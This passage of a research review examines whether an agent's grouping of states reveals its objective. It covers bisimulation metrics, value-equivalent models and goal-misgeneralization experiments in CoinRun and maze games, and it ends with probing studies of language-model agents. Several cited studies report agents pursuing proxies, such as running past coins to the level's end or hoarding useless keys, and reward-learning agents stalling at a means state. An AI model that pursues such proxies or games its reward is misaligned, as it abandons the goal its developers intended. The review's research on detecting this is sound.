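The on-policy metric compares average rewards, which can hide differences. An agent that tosses a coin in every state gets 5 on average in both Red and Mirror, so the two rooms are at distance 0, although the reward is on opposite sides. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as a flaw. They take the difference first and average afterwards:

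old: | average of r(s, a) − average of r(t, b) |

new: average of | r(s, a) − r(t, b) |

For the coin-tossing agent, the rewards in Red and Mirror match half the time and differ by 10 half the time, so the new distance between them is 5. But the rewards from two independent visits to Red also differ by 10 half the time, so the repair puts Red 5 away from itself, as far as it is from Mirror.

The revised method also adds an encoder for pairs of states and actions, and it lets training adjust how much weight rewards get relative to next states. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied the changes to MICo and to SimSR, a similar method that compares lists only by their angle. They added each version to an agent called DrQ-v2 and tested it on nine robot tasks. These are the average scores on four of them:

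| Task | DrQ-v2 alone | MICo: original → revised | SimSR: original → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Hard | 572 | 307 → 963 | 95 → 857 |
| Cheetah Run | 691 | 483 → 791 | 767 → 848 |
| Quadruped Walk | 680 | 249 → 652 | 575 → 786 |
| Reach Duplo | 206 | 192 → 217 | 91 → 212 |

The original versions of MICo and SimSR each did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven of the nine tasks. The revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight, and the revised SimSR beat it on all nine. Each bisimulation method had only three runs. The backgrounds were plain, so the results don't show how the methods handle distractions.

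The other two changes probably explain more of the improvement than the new reward formula does. In a further test on three tasks, removing either change usually lowered the score. The new formula averages the differences between sampled rewards, which MICo's original update already does when rewards depend on the action.

### When rewards are rare

Under the bisimulation metric, only rewards make two states differ. If an agent has found no reward yet, all the reward differences in its memory are 0. The encoder can then reduce the loss to 0 by giving every state the same list of numbers, because the distance between any two encoded states and the target for that distance are both 0. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this embedding collapse.

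In the eight-state example, an agent that starts out always going right gets nothing in Red, Small, Nine or Hall. The distances between these states are 0 for that policy, so the encoder is correct to merge them. But the policy's only input is the encoder's output. If the agent then happens to go left in Red and gets 10, it can't learn to treat Red differently from the other three until the encoder separates them again.

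The encoder's distances can instead grow without limit, because each target depends on those distances and errors can compound. Echchahed and Castro (2025) mention in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training can also be unstable because the policy keeps changing, and the correct distances change with it.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong stop the growth by capping the length of the lists. To prevent collapse, they give the agent a bonus for reaching situations that its dynamics model predicted badly. They also train the encoder to keep information that helps identify which action led from one state to the next. Their agent coped better with rare rewards and solved tasks with distractions on which earlier methods failed. But these remedies make the encoder keep information that the task's reward doesn't require, which an observer might wrongly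 attribute to the agent's goal.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the observed rewards in the metric with a network's predictions of them. It proves that, with this change, the states in a region without rewards can't all collapse together. The proof assumes that the predictions contain some random error, and in such a region that error keeps the states apart. So an observer would learn about the predictor from the distances there, not about any goal.

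### Noise that the encoder keeps

An encoder can retain irrelevant details even when rewards are plentiful. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, trained DBC in a maze where each state consisted of the agent's x and y coordinates and five random numbers. The reward depended only on the distance to a fixed goal. The encoder mostly ignored the random numbers when they were drawn afresh at every step, but it became much more sensitive to them when each number resembled its value at the previous step.

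The researchers traced this to the dynamics model. If noise persists, the model can predict it, so two states that differ only in noise appear to lead to different next states. The researchers confirmed that the model's predictions varied with the noise.

In an exact calculation, the noise should still disappear. Suppose two states differ only in their noise, the encoder places them D apart, and a fraction ρ of the gap remains after each step. Their rewards are the same, so the target distance is γρD. If the noise is drawn afresh at each step, ρ is 0 and the gap closes in one round. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95, each round closes only about 6% of the gap. The gap may never close fully if the policy, the critic and the dynamics model are all changing together. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), which adds a bisimulation loss to an agent that plans with a predictive model, also compares states by their learned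 dynamics and might have the same difficulty.

When Bastankhah and colleagues then changed the reward to depend only on x, the encoder became much less sensitive to y. This is some of the most direct evidence that a learned grouping can change with the reward function, although it comes from one simple maze and a paper that argues for a rival method.

### Models that only have to get values right

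Some agents plan ahead with a model of the world, and the model can leave things out too. Christopher Grimm and colleagues worked out how much in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They start from the one-step update, which takes a policy π and any function v that gives a number for each state:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

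A model has its own rewards and transitions, so its updates can differ from the true ones. For a chosen set of policies and set of functions, the model is value equivalent to the world if its updates equal the true ones in every state, for every policy and function in those sets.

For example, suppose every policy in the set goes left in Hall. In the world, going left gives no reward and leads to Red. In model A, it gives no reward and leads to Mirror. In model B, it gives a reward of 9 and leads to End. Both models match the world in everything else. The table shows the update for Hall.

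| Function v | World | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Values for an agent that always goes left | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Values for an agent that tosses a coin | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

If V* is the only function in the set, models A and B both pass. Adding the values for the agent that always goes left rules out A, because Mirror is worth nothing to that agent. Adding the coin-tosser's values rules out B. If every policy in the set went right in Hall, a model could predict any outcome for going left and still pass.

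Enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions can only rule out models. With all policies and all functions, only the true rewards and transitions remain. This is because the update is just the reward when v is 0 everywhere, and when v is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, the update also gives the probability of reaching that state.

Model B would mislead someone who looked inside the agent for its goal, even though the agent would still act optimally. The model assigns a reward to going left in Hall, when that move is only a step on the way to Red.

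*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm et al., 2021) relaxes the condition so that a model only has to give the right value for each policy in the set, not the right update for every function. Several models can meet this condition even if the set contains all policies. If the task had a second copy of End, a model could meet it without distinguishing the two copies, since both are worth 0 whatever the agent does. The paper also shows that the training of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without access to their rules, reduces an upper bound on the error in a model's policy values. So a strong agent's model may well omit much of its world.

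### Is an imposed grouping evidence of a goal?

When developers use the training reward to group an agent's states, the grouping isn't independent evidence that the agent pursues that reward, and neither are accurate value outputs. DBC's loss pushes Red and Small 6 apart whether the policy seeks out the larger reward or always goes left, so finding them apart is little evidence for either goal over the other.

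The maze test has the same problem. When the reward stopped depending on y, the encoder became less sensitive to y, but the loss required this, so the result is evidence about the loss rather than the agent's goal. To learn about the goal, an observer would have to look at how the policy uses the encoder's output, or study agents trained without such a loss.

What the encoder discards is more informative. If everything the agent sees passes through the encoder, and the encoder has discarded the colour of the walls, the agent can't be pursuing a goal that depends on seeing that colour. This rules out some goals but doesn't identify the one the agent has. It also requires checking that the information is gone, because the encoder should have discarded the noise in the maze but didn't.

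The information the encoder keeps is a poor guide to the agent's goals. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues proved that an ideal encoder of this kind keeps everything that causally influences the reward, including things that matter only as means. An encoder for a walking robot would keep its speed and the position of its legs, and the agent might have come to pursue either for its own sake.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

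An agent can discard a great deal if it has one fixed goal, but not if it has to be ready for many. The 2025 paper *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, showed how to extract a model of the world from a capable agent's policy. It proved that this model has to become more accurate as the agent gets better at its goals or can handle longer ones. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. Value equivalence also suggests that an agent with more goals can discard less, because a larger set of policies and functions leaves fewer acceptable models.

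It seems to follow that we can learn less about any single goal from a more general agent's grouping, as with the agent in the pixel game that had to be ready for either scoring rule. This is an inference, since the proof concerns transition probabilities, not groupings. The number of classes can also grow quickly with the number of goals. If a world has ten yes-or-no features and each possible goal depends on a different one, an agent built for one goal needs only two classes, but an agent ready for all ten needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

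Bastankhah and colleagues favour training an agent without reward, by having it learn as many skills with distinguishable outcomes as it can. The resulting grouping of states doesn't point to any one goal. In the maze, the encoder ignored the noise but kept both x and y, which a linear formula could recover almost perfectly. An observer could tell from this encoder what the agent can control, but not where it would go if given a reward.

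A general agent might still use a coarser grouping while it works on a particular goal, perhaps in the layers closest to its choice of action. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent several known goals and checking which distinctions between states appear or disappear from one goal to the next.

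## Do the groupings show the objective or a proxy for it?

In the most direct experiment so far, an agent's grouping by value reflected a proxy for the training objective, and its behaviour followed a different proxy. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video games in which something always accompanied the reward, and then separated the two. If an agent still gets past obstacles easily in a new level but heads for the wrong place, it has misgeneralized its goal rather than lost a skill.

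### A coin that was always at the end

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on new levels with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

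How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it is trying to, because the coin is often on its path anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that switched at random between moving right, up and right, and down and right got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, and they show it jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. A test with 100 levels for each player would have missed this gap, because the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for 50,000 levels.

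Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's outputs for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The outputs were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic therefore grouped together states that were equally far along, with or without a coin. Under the training objective, these states can have very different values, since a state one step from the coin is worth about 10 and a state in a level with no coin is worth 0. An observer who saw only this grouping could have guessed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level and correctly predicted that it would run past coins.

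The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's output peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An actor pursuing what the critic valued most would have stopped there or come back. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. So the grouping by value exposed one proxy, reaching the wall, but the agent acted on a different one, moving right.

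A PPO actor and critic can disagree because the actor learns from the critic but doesn't use it to choose actions. In CoinRun, every successful training episode ended at the coin, so neither got any feedback about what lay beyond the wall. Moving right worked well for the actor and the critic's high value for the wall was accurate, so the two didn't conflict during training.

Moving right might also be a habit rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues try to separate the two in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares how probable an agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seeking policies and under a mixture of "devices", which are fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of the agent. On a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong goal came from a goal-seeking policy, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they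 hit a memorised route. However, the researchers generated those paths from their own rules, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. The definition also requires the agent to get a low reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that "low" is never formally defined.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found other kinds of proxy in mazes. In one maze, the reward was cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so its position could not serve as a proxy. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had followed the colour rather than the shape.

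Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. Their PPO agents, also trained to find coloured objects in mazes, usually followed shape more than colour. The two studies used different objects and images, so we can't assume that an agent will prefer one kind of feature in every task. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to detect than the real objective or that come up more often.

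The last of their games is a maze with keys and chests. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key led to a reward. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show how many keys it is carrying.

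In training, an accurate critic would also have given a higher value to states with more keys, because each key could open another chest. We would therefore expect high values for keys both from an agent that wants chests and from one that wants keys. The two agents differ only when there are more keys than chests to open.

### How many exceptions does training need?

A few exceptions in training can be enough to stop an agent from relying on a proxy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, their agents went for the coin much more reliably in the tests. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original CoinRun result and then varied the coin's position less drastically. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' cheese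 maze, by contrast, agents used position as a proxy unless the region where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions may not be enough. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores poorly on the true goal. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.01 of the optimum, it may stop at this policy.

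In their experiments, the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the three tasks, a version of the cheese maze and a version of keys and chests, agents with standard training kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough for every task.

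They also tested a remedy based on regret, which is the difference between what an agent earns in a level and the most it could have earned. An adversary looks for high-regret levels for the agent to train on. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret in distinguishing levels, so it sees them more often. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version worked in all three tasks even at 0.001%, but it had to be told the highest possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than standard training in keys and chests, where agents rarely reach a high score by chance in the distinguishing levels. The method also needs a reward function that is correct in those unusual levels.

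### Why training data can't decide

As with the agent that always goes left, an observer can't use training data to distinguish the objective from a proxy that fits every training state equally well. Value outputs may not help either. A critic that has learned "10 at the coin" and a critic that has learned "10 at the wall" give the same numbers as long as the coin is at the wall. Collecting more levels of the same kind won't help the observer tell which goal the agent has, though it will make the observer more certain about what the agent does in those levels.

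An agent may stop visiting the states that would distinguish its objective from a proxy, even if the world contains such states. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In one of its examples, an agent starts near a key at the left of a corridor, fetches it and walks to a door at the right end that only the key can open. A competent agent always has the key when it is near the door, so it can use its position as a proxy for having the key.

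Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculated how often an agent would reach the last square before the door without the key:

| Chance of taking the best action at each step | Visits to the last square without the key |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.3% |
| 90% | Less than 0.1% |

As the agent improves, it produces less evidence of whether the key matters to it. At 80%, only about three in 1,000 visits to that square distinguish the two explanations.

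Suau and colleagues define the problem as a grouping that satisfies the conditions for bisimulation in all the states a policy visits, for the actions it takes there, but fails elsewhere. In the corridor, merging "near the door with the key" and "near the door without it" passes this weaker test because the policy never visits the second state. When the researchers started agents near the door without the key, PPO agents failed. DQN agents did well because their store of old experience still contained early, clumsy attempts. In a similar maze, DQN agents also started to fail when the researchers cut the store from 100,000 steps to 10,000.

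The agent's grouping can also depend on a detail of the training algorithm. Suau compared agents updated with raw action values to agents updated with advantages. With raw values, opening the door with the key has a weight of 1 and trying it without the key has a weight of 0, so the failed attempt causes no update. With advantages, a failed attempt has a weight between about −0.7 and −1, so even a rare failure has a large effect. Suau then gave each network the same position with and without the key and measured how much its action probabilities changed. The agents trained on advantages responded more to the key, and they also did well when they started near the door. But most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch, and this removed the benefit.

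An agent that ignores the key may have had the right goal in every situation it met and lost a distinction that it no longer needed. An observer could therefore be wrong to conclude that it only wants to reach the door.

### Means and ends

Value can mislead an observer even when the critic is perfectly accurate, because a state can be valuable without giving any reward. Hall and Nine both have a value of 9, but Hall only leads to a reward. An observer who mistook value for reward would conclude that the agent's objective rewards both states equally.

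This mistake would matter if Hall had a third action, waiting, that gave no reward and kept the agent in Hall. Under the training reward, waiting one step and then going left is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent would do better to go left at once. Now suppose we trained a new agent whose reward at each step was the value of the state it was in. Going left from Hall would be worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, but waiting forever would be worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. The new agent would stay in Hall and never collect the original reward.

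Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that mixing even a little value into the reward can have this effect. Their example has three states:

- A common state gives a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The next state is a means to the goal. It gives a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move on.
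- The goal gives a large reward, M, and then sends the agent back to the common state.

They judge a policy by its average reward per step. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, one round trip lasts 15 + 1 + 1 = 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the best policy averages 19/17, or about 1.12. The worst policy goes to the middle state and stays there, for an average of −1.

Without discounting, the value of a state is how much more total reward is expected under the best policy when starting there than when starting from some reference state. The formulas in the 2025 extended version give values of 0 for the common state, 16.8 for the middle state and 18.9 for the goal. The table shows what happens if an agent gets these values as its reward.

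| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step if value counts as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving round | 1.12 | 2.1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 16.8 |

The worst policy now looks best by a wide margin. With these numbers, a reward that is only 13% value and 87% true reward is enough to keep the agent in the middle state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, any fixed share of value will do this if M is large enough and ε small enough, and they expect the result to hold more widely. The danger is greatest when the agent can't return to the goal often but can stay at the means indefinitely.

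Developers can make this mistake when they learn a reward function from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. People consider what each option leads to as well as the rewards within it, but common methods assume that they compare only the rewards within the two options. Marklund and colleagues show that if people take those consequences into account when choosing between single steps from the same state, and there is enough data, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

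In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on such a learned reward played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Chess avoids this problem because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Van Roy (2025) writes in *Reward Learning* that a player cares about protecting the queen only as far as it helps to win, so the designer can reward only winning, not keeping the queen.

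The formula that recovers rewards from Q* avoids the mistake only if the critic is accurate. If the critic has learned to assign a high value to the end wall whether or not there is a coin, the formula will put the reward at the wall.

The agent with the keys may also have mistaken a means for the end. Keys were a means in training, and the agent kept collecting them when they no longer led to anything. If the agent learned the wrong goal, the remedy is different than if an observer guessed its goal wrongly. The two cases can be told apart only in states where the means no longer leads to the end.

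### A test for separating the objective from a proxy

These experiments suggest a procedure for checking what a grouping reflects:

1. Name the training objective and at least one proxy that fits the training data equally well. Include any means that always led to the reward.
2. Build states in which the candidates differ, changing one thing at a time. For example, remove the coin but keep the agent's position the same.
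3. Group these states by the agent's value outputs, and separately by its actions.
4. For each grouping, find the candidate that fits best, and write down what it predicts in states that played no part in the comparison.
5. Run the agent in those states. Compare the results with a baseline that ignores all the candidates, and repeat the test on agents from other training runs.

Langosco and colleagues did most of this for CoinRun. The table sets out what three candidate goals predict and what they found.

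| Test | Goal: the coin | Goal: the end wall | Goal: moving right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, coin placed elsewhere | Goes to the coin | Passes it | Passes it | Usually passed it |
| Critic, coin present or absent | Higher with the coin | No difference | No difference | No discernible difference |
| Critic, at the permeable wall | No peak without a coin | Peaks at the wall | No peak at the wall | Peaked at the wall |
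| Actor, at the permeable wall | Depends on where the coin is | Stops or comes back | Goes through | Went through 114 times out of 114 |

After the first two tests, an observer could rule out the coin but not decide between the wall and moving right. The third test suggests the wall. An observer who stopped there and used the critic to predict behaviour would have been wrong all 114 times in the fourth test, so the test has to measure values and actions separately and then check the prediction.

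The procedure can compare only goals that somebody has thought of. Armstrong and colleagues tried to automate the search for candidate goals with an algorithm that their company owns. Given 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward information, it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. After a person picked the right one, further training with it raised the agent's success rate from 59% to 72%. They tested the algorithm only on CoinRun, where the two candidates are easy to tell apart by eye.

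Building the right states can also be difficult. A level without a coin is easy to make in a game, but it is unlike anything in training, so the network may give it a meaningless value. Small changes to several levels are more informative than one strange level, because an odd response is less likely to recur in all of them.

### Predicting what an agent will choose

Brown and Young ran the last part of such a test on a large scale. They trained 298 agents to find objects in mazes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different targets. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, usually a pair it had never had to choose between, and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, with 100 trials for each.

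They first checked whether the agents' choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. For 108 of the agents, they gave every object a score based on three-quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Training didn't require this consistency, since the rewards had never depended on a choice between most of these objects.

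They then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their model gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on a target raises the values of its features until the target's value reaches a fixed level, and the increase is larger for features that the network learns faster.

Suppose training raises the target object's total value to 4, and the shape gains four times as much value as the colour. After training on a red cross, "cross" has a value of 3.2 and "red" has a value of 0.8. If we then train the agent on a red ring, the object's total value starts at 0.8 and must rise by 3.2. "Ring" rises to 2.56 and "red" to 1.44, while "cross" stays at 3.2. The agent now values the red ring at 4 and the red cross at 4.64, although the red ring was its most recent target.

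Brown and Young saw each part of this pattern in their agents. Values from the first stage persisted, and features that appeared in both targets became stronger and hindered the learning of new features. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that used only the latest target did worse. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that left it out did almost as well as the full model.

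An agent's preferences can reflect an objective that its developers have since replaced. An observer who compares the agent's grouping of states only with the latest reward function might mistake an old goal for a proxy or for noise. The test should therefore also compare the grouping with earlier training objectives.

The study provides limited evidence about groupings because Brown and Young measured choices, not value outputs or internal activity. Their results therefore don't show whether the critics had the same preferences as the actors. They also used one algorithm and trained only one agent for most training histories. They name DQN and other methods that learn action values as an important next step. Repeating Langosco and colleagues' comparison of actor and critic across Brown and Young's training histories would show how often an agent's values and actions indicate different goals.

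## Does the approach work on language model agents?

No study appears to have recovered a language model's unknown objective from the way it groups states. Researchers have read maps, plans and subgoals from the internal activity of similar models, and adapted the bisimulation metric to compare an agent's behaviour across runs. But they always already knew the goal, because they had written it into the prompt or built the training data around it.

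A language model agent uses a language model to choose its actions. At each step, the model reads a text record of the task so far and writes the next action, such as a reply to a customer or a call to a flight-booking tool.

### Which definitions carry over

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* defines the state as the full record of the agent's observations and actions so far. This makes the process Markov, because the record includes everything the agent has seen. But the record grows at every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and two records can describe the same situation in quite different words.

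If the world has a fixed number of states and no randomness, the Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that two records lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. On an open grid, "left, up" and "up, left" lead to the same square, so a model that has recovered the squares should allow the same moves after either. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built tests on this idea for games, logic puzzles and navigation in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. This way of grouping records doesn't depend on any reward, so it concerns a model's knowledge of the world rather than its goals.

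Rewards are harder to handle. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then typically train it on several kinds of reward, such as people's ratings and automatic checks of finished work. Outsiders seldom know all of these rewards, so they can't calculate a single reference grouping from them. The finished model also outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, not values. PPO trains a critic to estimate values, but the agent can run without it after training, and GRPO, a newer algorithm, has no critic.

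A language model agent usually gets its task from the prompt, so the same model can pursue a different goal in every conversation. The definitions can cover this if the state includes the requested task.

| Earlier grouping or distance | What an observer can do with a language model agent |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation, Q* and best-action classes | Calculate them as before, if the task is simple enough to write down with its rewards |
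| Classes based on value outputs | Probe for progress towards the goal, or average the results of many runs from the same record |
| Classes based on internal activity | Compare activity as before, after choosing a layer and a position in the text |
| Classes based on behaviour | Judge whether differently worded actions do the same thing |
| On-policy bisimulation distance | Replace the difference in reward with disagreement between actions |

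Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, used the first row of the table. In their task, objects lie in a row of containers, and the prompt describes the current and desired arrangements. Bisimulation requires tracking the agent's position and every object in both arrangements, but not the containers' names. The Q* grouping requires tracking only the containers still to visit, the next object to move, and what the agent holds or can reach. The best action depends only on the next object and its direction.

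They then trained small networks as probes to recover each set of facts from the models' activity. Fine-tuning raised the share of tasks in which Llama 2 13B reached the desired arrangement from 3% to 88%, and raised Mistral 7B's share from 2% to 92%. Models that could do the task tended to keep the facts needed to act well rather than the full arrangement, while models that performed almost at random kept none of the groupings well.

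An observer who knew only which facts survived could guess a lot about this task. But they would be guessing what the prompt asked for, and they would first have to think of the right facts to probe.

Some agents have state groupings that people can read. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the raw record with a short list of facts that a learned program updates. In one household task, the list holds the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target location, what it is carrying and the phase of the task. Hiding groups of facts lowered success by up to 36.1 percentage points, so the agent did use them. Like DBC's encoder, though, this grouping was designed for a known task, and it reveals little about any goal the model brings with it.

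### Reading a map and a plan

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes in one agent. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a grid drawn in text characters and asked it to reach a marked square by the shortest route. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on 7 × 7 grids to 79% on 15 × 15 grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid did not significantly change the agent's performance. An agent that grouped states by homomorphism would show this pattern, but so could an agent that represented mirror images separately and solved them equally well.

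The researchers recorded the model's activity just before and just after it reasoned about its move. They trained one probe to predict what each square contained, which gave a rough map of the grid. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network got 75.7% of squares right, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The map usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was inaccurate for walls.

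On average, 58% of the agent's mistakes were optimal moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. On the smallest grids, 87% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the real one, which also suggests errors in the probe.

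Other probes estimated the number of steps to the goal, which can stand in for value here, as in the maze study. The best one was off by 2.67 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, a square three steps farther away is worth 27% less, so the estimates would support only a coarse grouping by value.

After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of decoding the map from its activity fell from 75% to 60%. But a probe for the agent's plan got better at predicting the first move, with accuracy rising from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. For the first five moves together, activity from before the reasoning gave better predictions, with 7.3% accuracy. An observer could therefore find states grouped more by position before reasoning and more by next action afterwards, even though the goal had not changed.

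It is unclear whether the agent uses the information that the probes read. Arghal and colleagues made a copy of the grid with the agent or the goal moved, then transferred the model's activity between the two versions. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes worked. Replacing it in all the layers could change the move, but that doesn't separate the effect of the map or the goal from the effect of everything else the model had computed.

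### Whose subgoal is it?

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) had more success with interventions in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the moves of expert agents in a grid world. The experts visited coloured squares in a set order, and the training records contained no rewards or subgoals. A linear probe could still decode the expert's current subgoal from the transformer's activity, with growing confidence as the expert's path revealed where it was heading.

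To test whether they could control the transformer through its internal activity, the researchers trained a separate adjustment for each subgoal. Each adjustment replaces e, the list of numbers in one layer, with e + Ue, where U is a matrix of learned weights. Switching the adjustments on in the right order made the transformer complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders it had never seen. The adjustments worked best in the middle layers, although the probe could still detect the subgoal in the last layer, so the best layer for reading a goal may not be the best one for changing it.

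The probe and these adjustments both required the correct subgoal labels. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network, without labels, to generate adjustments and decide when to switch between them. Its adjustments came to correspond to meaningful subgoals. This is a promising step towards finding goals nobody has named, but the researchers had built the world out of such subgoals and could recognise them.

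The subgoals also belonged to the experts. The transformer represented them because they helped it predict what an expert would do next. A language model trained on human writing can similarly predict text better by representing the goals of the people described in it, so a goal that an observer can read from the model's activity may not be one the model pursues.

### A distance that needs no reward

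Recursive semantic divergence (RSD) avoids the need for a known reward by comparing actions. For two records s and t, the distance is

U(s, t) = average disagreement between the next actions + γ × average of U(s′, t′)

Another language model, GPT-4.1, scores the disagreement as 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. As in MICo, a state can have a nonzero distance from itself. This self-distance, U(s, s), is the quantity of interest here because it measures how far two independent runs from the same record will diverge.

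A small U(s, s) also limits how varied the next action can be. If U(s, s) is 0.1, the average disagreement at the next step is at most 0.1, since later steps can only add to the total. Actions that aren't equivalent disagree by at least 0.5, so two independent choices fall into different classes at most 20% of the time. This is possible only if one class contains at least 80% of the agent's choices.

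The researchers used this score as a penalty when training eight combinations of model and benchmark. They measured RSD, the variation in an agent's progress between runs relative to its average progress. RSD fell in seven combinations, with the largest drop from 0.90 to 0.44. In the eighth it rose from 0.78 to 0.89, partly because the agent had come to do badly at one task more consistently. An agent that always failed in the same way would get a perfect RSD, so RSD measures consistency and not the pursuit of any particular goal.

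The approach can also separate runs that serve the same goal. Suppose one run books a hotel and then a flight, another books the flight first, and both end with the same confirmation. GPT-4.1 scores the first two pairs of actions as contradictions. With γ at 0.8, the runs are 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 apart, although the customer gets the same trip. In a check of the scoring, GPT-4.1 labelled all 695 pairs of calls to different tools as contradictions.

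Inferring a goal would require comparing records from different tasks to find out which situations the agent treats alike, but the RSD network learned only from pairs of runs on the same task. The network's input is also a numerical summary of the text made by a separate model, so records with similar wording may end up close together even if the agent would act differently after them.

### Inferring the objective from outputs

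Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't require grouping states. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each trained model, they looked for a reward function that scored its outputs above the more toxic outputs of the original model. The recovered functions separated toxic from harmless sentences with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter one.

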